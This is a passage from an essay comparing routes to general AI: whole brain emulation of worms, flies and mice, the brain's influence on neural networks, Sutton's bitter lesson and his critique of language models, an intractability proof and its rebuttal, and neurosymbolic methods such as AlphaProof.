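This makes reverse-engineering the brain more plausible, but it also brings it closer to cognitive science. Someone who wants only the brain's functions and algorithms is working at Marr's upper two levels, which psychologists can study through behavior. Byrnes doubts that behavior is enough, because adults' behavior mostly reflects what they have already learned and babies' behavior mostly reflects instinct, so neither clearly shows how the brain learns. Psychologists can reply that careful experiments reveal a lot about how people learn by showing which guesses they favor when they have little evidence. The dispute is over how much biology to add to psychology, which is a much narrower question than whether to copy the brain.

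### How to copy a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation avoids the search for principles. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the person's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

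The process has five steps:

1. **Record.** Researchers measure the activity of neurons in a living animal, for instance by making the neurons glow when they fire.
2. **Scan.** They cut the preserved brain into slices tens of nanometers thick for an electron microscope, or swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary microscope can show the connections.
3. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
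4. **Model.** Programmers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and use the recordings to set the numbers in them.
5. **Run.** The model controls a real or simulated body, and researchers compare its activity and behavior with the animal's.

Steps 1 and 4 weaken the idea that a copy needs no theory. A photograph of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, does not show exactly how strong the synapse is or how it changes with experience. Researchers have to measure these properties or work out rules for inferring them. An emulation therefore needs a good theory of neurons, even if it may not need a theory of intelligence.

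The numbers also grow very quickly from one animal to the next. The fly figures below come from Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The lower human synapse count comes from the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), and the higher one is based on Bostrom's older figure of about 5,000 synapses per neuron.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring diagram |
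|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 5,000 | Complete in 1986 |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Complete in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 523 million in one cubic millimeter of cortex | About 0.2% of the brain, only partly corrected |
| Human | About 86 billion | 170 to 500 trillion | One cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

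IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain project in May 2005. According to a postscript Bostrom added that October, they planned to build an accurate software copy of one column of cortex within two or three years. It would contain 10,000 detailed neurons and between 10 and 100 million synapses. Simulating a whole human brain was a later goal, and Bostrom calculated that doing so in real time would take nearly 100,000 times the power of the fastest computer of the day.

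In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and roughly €1 billion in funding over a decade. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. That understates the shortfall, since more than twenty years after Blue Brain began, no one has emulated a mouse, let alone a person. Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that mouse models still cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

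More computing power would not have fixed this. The State of Brain Emulation Report's summary of the field, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier. Schons estimates that about 20 modern graphics chips could run a simple model of every neuron in a mouse brain, but nobody knows what numbers to put into the model.

A simulation can match the human brain in size without copying it. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

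### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and should be the easiest case for reverse-engineering. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work in which they traced neurons across printed photographs with colored pens. The diagram combined material from five worms and cost an estimated $5 million in today's money, or about $16,500 per neuron.

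OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, used the diagram to simulate the worm from its cells up to its movements. Scientists had measured the electrical properties of very few of the worm's neurons, so the programmers filled the gaps with values from other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that information flowed only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm got no sensory feedback from its movements. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added basic senses and reproduced the worm's zigzag path. But its synapses never change, so it cannot learn, whereas real worms can learn to associate a smell with food.

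A 2023 experiment helps explain why the wiring diagram was not enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the paths that the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse, and no wiring diagram shows these signals. The worm has genes for over 300 of the small proteins that carry many of them.

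Schons considers the worm an unfair test. It twists and swings its head so much that the best recordings capture only about half its neurons, and less than a third when it moves freely, so a larger animal that holds still may be easier to emulate. This is a good reason not to treat the worm as proof that emulation is impossible, but it doesn't show that a scan alone would be enough, because a scan of any brain would miss the chemical signals that Randi found.

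### What the fly models can do

The brain route's best results so far have come from fruit flies. The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2024, after people had spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and called it the largest brain map yet. The map contains about 166,700 neurons. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the project took ten years and that correcting the map took 44 person-years.

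Philip Shiu and colleagues had already turned the 2024 diagram into a very simple working model. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they gave every neuron the same properties. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, and it was negative if the connection suppressed activity. So if one neuron has 12 excitatory synapses onto another, each of its signals pushes the second neuron 12 times as hard as a single synapse would.

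When Shiu's group activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and the firing patterns roughly matched those in real flies. The group had not trained the model to do this and had adjusted only the one constant, by trial and error, so the result is evidence that a fly's wiring determines much of how it feeds. The success was narrow, though. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and that the model did not fly, learn or socialize.

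Other researchers modeled the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, their model accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images. But most models of this kind have confirmed simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its engineers connected Shiu's model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program translates events such as a taste of sugar into activity in the sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads a few of the neurons that send commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. But the brain model only sends commands such as "turn" or "go forward", and separate software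 moves the legs. Eon's engineers adapted that software, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton's team connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body, trained software to translate between them, and got the fly to walk. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs after enough training, a walking fly is very little evidence that the brain model is right. A sensible test would compare the real wiring with a random network. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

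This criticism applies to the walking but not to Shiu's feeding experiment, which involved no such training. It also applies to many of the demonstrations that followed the September map. Within days, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not really use the wiring to turn sensing into action. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

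Even a perfect copy of a fly's brain might not bring engineers much closer to general intelligence. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little from fly to fly and that inborn wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. Bostrom's argument was about copying that flexible, general-purpose cortex, and the animals whose brains researchers can map completely have the least of it.

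### From mice to people

The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The map is especially useful because researchers recorded activity in the same tissue before slicing it. However, they have corrected the tracings of only a small fraction of the neurons. Correcting a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

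The estimated cost of mapping a whole mouse brain is falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human correction. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, largely because of better ways of swelling and labeling tissue and a Google program that cuts the correction work about 80-fold.

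Recording activity is harder. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution. The record for mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure, then apply those rules to larger brains, but no one has shown that this works.

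Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he admits the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. These first emulations would probably combine data from many individuals instead of copying one person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* also suggests that a human brain simulation is a few decades away.

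The need to model learning could delay human emulation further. According to the memo on emulation and the AI transition, most models keep synapses fixed, so they can respond but cannot form lasting memories. Researchers would need to examine the same synapses repeatedly to learn how they change over days, but the best scanning methods destroy the tissue the first time. A copy of a human brain with fixed synapses might hold a brief conversation, but without learning it would not have general intelligence. The memo concludes that a human emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI is reached by another route, and the record so far supports that judgment.

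### What neural networks took from the brain

Neural networks are the best success that reverse-engineering the brain can claim, if they count as an example of it. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that simplified neurons could carry out logic, and Rosenblatt's Perceptron followed in 1958. The idea of many simple units with adjustable connections clearly came from the brain.

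In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in particular places and patterns. Their findings inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's layered vision network of 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits. These convolutional networks slide the same small detector across the whole image. A detector that covers 9 pixels needs only 9 adjustable numbers, even if the network applies it at 10,000 positions. If the network had a separate detector at every position, it would need 90,000.

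Hubel and Wiesel had found, however, that the cat's neurons varied a great deal in shape and in how much of the scene they covered. Fukushima borrowed the general plan from biology but contradicted this finding by using identical copies of neurons, a simplification that was one of the main reasons the networks were practical. DiCarlo is right that brain measurements pointed engineers in a useful direction, but a faithful copy would have been much harder to train.

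Reward learning owes more to psychology than to the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn to expect rewards, and also to build machines that could do it. Their method, temporal difference learning, improves each prediction by comparing it with the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and after the next move at 60%. With a step size of 0.1 and no reward yet, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 51% without waiting for the game to end. (The full version usually also gives later rewards slightly less weight.) Sutton and Barto had studied much the same animal experiments in 1981, before Sutton worked out the full method, but they lacked a clear statement of the mathematical problem. The finding that the brain chemical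 dopamine seems to signal this kind of prediction error came in the 1990s.

### What came from engineering

Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of these networks, did not come from measurements of the brain either, and Bostrom called it "biologically unrealistic". The brain may do something similar, but engineers adopted backpropagation without knowing whether it does.

Attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, is a good test case because neuroscientists had the idea first. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray traces an early version to a 1998 model of how striking parts of a scene catch the eye. Neuroscientists cited the model widely, but it had little effect on AI. In 2014 computer scientists invented attention again to solve a problem in translation. Their networks had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they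 translated long sentences poorly. Attention gave the network access to all the original words at each step, with more weight on the ones that mattered for the next word of the translation.

Earlier translation networks read one word at a time and fed their results back into themselves, somewhat as the brain's looping circuits do. In 2017 engineers removed the loops but kept the attention mechanism, producing the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Removing this brain-like feature improved the networks. Researchers found only later that transformers predict brain activity during language tasks better than other language models do, and then began to look for something like attention in the brain.

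Supporters of "NeuroAI", which uses brain research to improve AI, see this history differently. Murray quotes a 2023 paper in which Anthony Zador and colleagues call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and ask for more investment in it. Murray sides with the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, who argues that ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. Engineers work out what a problem requires, and neuroscientists then use the solution to make sense of the brain. Recordings of neurons don't directly show what the neurons compute, so a researcher needs some idea of what to look for.

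Gershman does see a use for neuroscience in AI. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists later find something like it in the brain, that is a sign the method is good for humanlike intelligence. This is a much smaller role than reverse-engineering, because the brain only helps to check a method that engineers have already invented.

A fair objection to Gershman's account comes from *Neuroscience needs engineers* in The Transmitter, where a neuroscientist in Cambridge's engineering department argues that brain-inspired AI is "what we see around us today" and that people wrongly separate ideas from where they came from. Without McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt, engineers might have given up on networks of simple units or never tried them. Gershman's examples explain how researchers refined neural networks better than they explain why anyone thought of building them.

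### Scoring the brain route twice

The result depends mainly on what counts as copying the brain.

| | Neural networks count as brain-based | Neural networks do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Best results | Image recognition, reward learning, language models | Partial models of worms and flies |
| Progress toward general intelligence | More than any other route | Very little, apart from some useful ideas |
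| Must someone understand the brain first? | A rough idea of neurons helped, but detailed understanding was not needed | No evidence for it so far |

Deep networks arguably count as a result of reverse-engineering the brain, because their basic design came from biology and still shows it. Shimon Ullman describes them as a "highly reductionist" model of the brain's circuits. The argument against this is that engineers kept very little of the biology. The 2025 summary of brain emulation research compares modern AI designs to glass crystals that sparkle like diamonds, and calls them "fundamentally different from brains".

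Reverse-engineering requires more than loose inspiration, so the second column is the fairer measure. McCulloch and Pitts knew roughly how neurons signal to one another, but neither they nor the people who built language models knew how a brain understands a sentence.

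## The case for general learning at large scale

Language models came from general learning at large scale. The best-known defense of that approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal difference learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on what people know about a task.

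### The bitter lesson

In Sutton's explanation, a research team uses roughly the same computers throughout a project, so the obvious way to improve its program is to add human knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, however, computing gets far cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. If a chess program must do six times as much work to look one move further ahead, a hundred times the computing power lets it look two or three moves further without any new ideas about chess. A program that relies on hand-written rules gains much less from a faster computer.

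According to Sutton, AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying. Progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from people who scaled up search or learning instead. He admits that a team could in principle combine the two approaches. In practice, though, researchers have limited time and become attached to their own ideas, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computing power harder to use.

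He also argues that this will continue. What a mind knows about space, objects and other people is endlessly complicated because the world is, so nobody will finish writing it down. He concludes that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering such things.

This counts directly against designs based on psychology. Sutton says that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run, and Newell and Simon used transcripts to find out how people think. The same reasoning applies to copying particular circuits of the cortex, since they are also a ready-made solution that may not suit a computer, though Sutton's essay does not discuss copying the brain. Convolutional networks, which keep little of the biology, fit the lesson well.

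Sutton objects to content that people write into AI systems by hand, but his lesson is compatible with much of both rival approaches. Search, the core of classical AI, is one of the two methods that he says can use unlimited computing power. If neuroscientists discovered the brain's learning rule, that would be a general method too. Sutton also borrows from psychology. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he describes animal learning as a source of inspiration for AI but not a constraint on it.

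### Five tasks with scores

The lesson is a claim about history, so the best evidence comes from tasks where more hand-built systems and more general ones were scored on the same test.

| Task | More hand-built | More learned | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero | 1,000 games, 2018 | AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest |
| Go | Crazy Stone, Zen and three other programs | AlphaGo | 495 games, 2016 | AlphaGo won 494 |
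| Speech recognition | Statistical model without a deep network | Similar model with a deep network | Recorded phone calls, 2011 | Words wrong: 27.4% against 18.5% |
| Image recognition | Hand-designed visual features | AlexNet, a convolutional network | ImageNet contest, 2012 | Right label not among five guesses: 26.2% against 15.3% |
| Translation | Systran's rules | Google's statistical system | Arabic news into English, 2005 | BLEU score: 0.11 against 0.51 |

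According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that brute force would produce a weak chess player at best. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997 by beating Kasparov 3½–2½. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were "not good losers" and objected that people did not play that way. But Deep Blue is a less pure example of brute force than Sutton's essay suggests, because it also used expert rules and a collection of grandmasters' games.

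AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat the chess program Stockfish, whose programmers had spent years refining its rules for judging a position, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

AlphaGo learned Go from human games before it improved through self-play, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) notes that most institutions could not afford the computing this required. It also describes Olivaw, a program that reached the level of the best human players at the simpler game of Othello after fairly short training.

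All these game programs kept one symbolic part, tree search. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, while ordinary code applies the exact rules and explores possible continuations. DeepMind found that the full program had a playing-strength rating of 5,185, while the network alone reached only 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. (A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten of every eleven games.) So DeepMind could do without human knowledge of strategy, but it still needed the kind of search that Newell and Simon had put at the center of intelligence.

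**Speech recognition.** Harpy, the best system in 1976 in a competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, relied partly on human knowledge, although Sutton describes the competition as a win for statistical methods over such knowledge. Harpy's programmers had compiled a grammar and pronunciations written by people into one large network that the computer could search quickly. The system correctly interpreted about 95% of test sentences, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Its rival Hearsay-II, in which separate modules for sounds, words and grammar exchanged hypotheses, scored roughly 90%.

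Statistical methods won more clearly in the following decades, with hidden Markov models. These treat speech as a chain of hidden states, each producing sounds with probabilities learned from recordings. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. By 2011 the losing system in the table was itself a hidden Markov model. The winner kept that framework and a pronunciation dictionary, and used a deep network to match sounds to the states.

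Earlier image-recognition programs looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen. AlexNet learned its own features from 1.2 million labeled photographs, and similar networks soon dominated the field. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes their success to the combination of convolutional design, enough training data, and fast graphics chips. Computing power was therefore only part of the explanation, and people had supplied the labels for the photographs.

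**Translation.** Sutton does not discuss translation, but the pattern is similar. The 2005 BLEU scores exaggerate the difference, however. BLEU counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with human translations, which favors systems that learned from such texts. When Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues asked people to judge French-to-English translations in 2006, Systran did better than expected from its BLEU score. Stronger evidence came in 2016, when Google reported that its new neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its statistical one, as judged by people. Even the neural system used beam search, a technique from Harpy, to keep only the most promising partial sentences as the translation grew.

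The more general method won all five contests, which is strong evidence against writing in expertise by hand. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Sutton knew the results when he chose these cases, and because in each task a computer can score the answers or learn from a large supply of examples. Brooks's tests of designing a hospital ward and caring for an old man at home offer neither advantage.

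### What trained models can do in late 2026

Language models have since extended this pattern to abstract reasoning, where symbolic AI used to be strongest. When the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath problem set, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from Understanding AI, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude that November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859.

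The models are less dominant in work with looser standards. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept a model's code changes. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has the best score of the models compared, 49.1%. Physical tasks are also still difficult. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

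These results did not require programmers to write down how to do research mathematics, or neuroscientists to find out how mathematicians' brains do it. They support the view that engineers can go very far without understanding the brain, but they also make it less likely that hand-written symbolic programs will reach general intelligence first.

### Human knowledge in the data

In a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rogers argues that the bitter lesson has a loophole. Sutton warned researchers against building in their own understanding of a task, but his warning doesn't cover the knowledge in the training data. A chess program can create as many games as it needs by playing itself, while a language model needs text, most of which people had to write. In Rogers's view, scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge.

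Developers also select that knowledge carefully. Some test different mixtures of training text to see which gives the best results on chosen benchmarks. Rogers compares this to classical AI, except that programmers then wrote hundreds of patterns by hand and now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. The approach works well for common cases, since any large sample of language contains them, but nobody knows which rare cases are missing. GPT-4's trouble counting 29 letters is a small example of a model doing worse when the right answer is uncommon.

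Rogers argues that having a model write more training text doesn't remove the dependence on people, because that model learned from them too. It can produce more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't supply the facts.

Rogers is also suspicious of benchmark scores. OpenAI had exclusive access to FrontierMath data when it announced earlier results, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed this. That is a fair reason to be cautious about any single score. However, nobody could have given Claude the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, so access to test questions can't explain everything these models do.

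The argument seriously weakens the claim that computing power alone is enough, though Sutton did not go that far. It helps symbolic AI much less. People wrote most of the internet for one another in ordinary language, and networks could learn from it without anyone first translating it into logic, the step that had made hand-building systems so laborious. In mathematics and programming, a computer can also check many answers automatically, so a model can go beyond imitation and practice by trial and error, somewhat as AlphaZero did.

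### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton himself criticizes language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that they mimic people who understand the world instead of learning how the world works. A model learns what a person would say in a situation, while an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens. Sutton thinks intelligence requires a goal, because without one no action is better than another. He does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

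He also complains that language models stop learning when people start using them. A model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but its connection strengths normally stay fixed. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, mentions the coding tool Cursor as an exception because it updates one of its models with data from many users at once. That does not let a single user teach the model something specific, and training on one example at a time tends to damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

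Sutton believes this can be fixed. He would give every connection its own learning speed, so that learning something new changes only a few connections. He would also keep adding units with random connections, so that the network does not run out of new features to try. He and his colleagues have published an algorithm for adding these units, called continual backpropagation. He still describes language models as an "amazing scientific breakthrough", but thinks skillful use of language is only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

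Sutton says language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use enormous computing power, but they rely on a limited supply of human text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Human text contains little about how to do that, and engineers who wanted to simulate it would first have to work out most of the answer themselves. Sutton and Javed would instead have the drone learn by trial and error.

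Patel replies that a model can learn first by imitation and later from experience. A model trained on a large amount of text already makes sensible attempts at a problem, and a developer can then reward the ones that succeed. By the time of the interview, models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, whereas a learner has to discover the consequences of acting in the physical world.

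They also disagree about how people learn. Sutton says that animals do not learn from examples of correct behavior, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on hunting seals in the Arctic. The skill involves so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts this but considers such imitation a thin layer on top of trial and error. That layer matters a great deal for AGI, since educated adults learn much of what they can do from other people.

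In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilization. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors closer to Sutton's vision. Yet he accepts part of the criticism in the essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), observing that AI companies still train their models in advance on skills such as using a web browser, which suggests they do not expect the models to learn these skills on the job. He adds that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company or setting.

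Progress in mathematics since then favors Patel's view that imitation is a useful starting point. Sutton's complaint about learning still stands, and it matters because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. It doesn't directly support symbolic AI, because Sutton wants a better learner rather than a library of rules. But he and Javed also want that learner to form its own abstract concepts, build a model of the world and plan with it. Cognitive scientists have long tried to explain these abilities, so their theories might help, as long as the machine learns its concepts and world model for itself.

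### The intractability theorem

A proof that learning at scale can't work would be a much stronger objection, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist, but they claim that no method could find one from examples of human behavior in any realistic amount of time.

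They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many pairs of situations and human responses as she likes. Each situation *s* is a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can get. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) is a response a person might give] ≥ chance + *ε*(*n*)

If two of eight possible responses are humanlike, guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. The margin over chance, *ε*(*n*), may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program would need to be right only 25.01% of the time. The learning method may also fail often, as long as its own chance of success stays within the same limit on how fast it shrinks.

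The theorem grants Dr. Ingenia several other advantages:

- Her samples are random and unbiased.
- The data contain no errors or irrelevant material.
- She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented.
- A program that meets the standard definitely exists.

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies data in which each string has the label 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with *n* that no computer could keep up. (As usual in this field, the result assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution.)

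Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the Perfect-vs-Chance data and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If that program beat a coin toss, the labels would be predictable; otherwise, they almost certainly would not be. She would then have a fast way to solve a problem that has no fast solution, so such a method can't exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human in casual tests but fail careful ones. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, and argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because assembling the pieces would require solving the same intractable problem. They also criticize Herbert Simon's early expectation that programs would soon match the range of the human mind. If they were right,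 symbolic AI would not benefit from the failure of large-scale learning.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires a method that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently, while Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behavior, which is highly structured. People playing chess, for example, nearly always make legal moves. The theorem shows that every fast method fails on some data, but van Rooij and colleagues never show that human behavior is such data.

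Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in its mathematics refers to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no computer can learn to recognize ImageNet photographs, which AlexNet did in 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Real learning methods also have built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data better than others. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same detectors across an image, which suits photographs but would not help with random labels. A sound proof would have to show that no such tendency suits human behavior.

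Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by noting that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones that scramble information beyond recovery. People have small working memories and do complicated calculations on paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps they wrote down might have a much easier task. If the training data also contained a program for the procedure, the difficulty might disappear.

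He does not claim to have shown that learning will succeed, and nobody has proved it. But the theorem does not settle that question either. It is also about imitating people, and a machine could have general intelligence while handling many situations in ways that no person would.

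## The case for joining neural networks and symbols

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI expect general intelligence to combine a neural network that learns with a symbolic part that follows rules exactly. DeepMind's Go program also combines a network with a symbolic part, tree search, which DeepMind kept when it removed human strategy from the program. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such combinations since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Most AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey agreed at least that networks alone would not reach human level.

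The idea is older than AI itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces it to the logical neurons that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943.

### What each method lacks

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that logic alone has three problems. Nobody can write down everything a program needs to know about a real situation. Much of what people do write down is true only most of the time. And logic is poorly suited to sights and sounds. A black-and-white image of just 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible forms, a number with 78 digits, so nobody could write a rule for each.

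Networks handle such data well but have weaknesses of their own. They need many examples, and they often do worse when conditions differ from those in training. People can't easily add a known fact to a network or find out why it gave a particular answer. Because a network works with probabilities, it may also give an answer that breaks a well-known rule. A symbolic rule such as "x + 0 = x", by contrast, covers every number, including numbers that have never appeared in any text.

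Belle and Marcus conclude that combining neural networks and symbols is "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. Marcus had already argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that AI also needs stores of knowledge, better reasoning and models of how the world works.

The weak step in this argument is from "networks reason unreliably" to "AI needs a separate symbolic part". A brain is a network of neurons, so if people manipulate symbols, as Marcus believes, some networks can do it. *The Next Decade in AI* accepts this as a possibility in principle, alongside hybrids and networks that do without symbols. Logic can't settle which of these will work. Geoffrey Hinton saw no future for symbols. Marcus recalls that in 2015 Hinton compared them to the luminiferous aether, a nonexistent substance that physicists once thought light needed to travel through.

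The Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* questions whether people have the exact models of the world that Marcus finds missing in neural networks. It suggests that human thought consists of messy patterns that come close to the formal ideal when they work well. This seems a reasonable reply if the goal is human-level AI. Most adults make mistakes in long division, so they use paper or a calculator. A machine that did the same would be no less intelligent than they are, though it would still need the paper or calculator.

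### Ways to combine them

A network can guide a symbolic search. AlphaGo worked this way, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the same idea to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The network proposes a step, Lean rejects it if it is invalid and otherwise shows what remains to be proved, and the search continues from there. In 2024, people translated the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, into formal language. AlphaProof and a partner program for geometry then solved four of the six, which Lean's website lists as a silver-medal performance.

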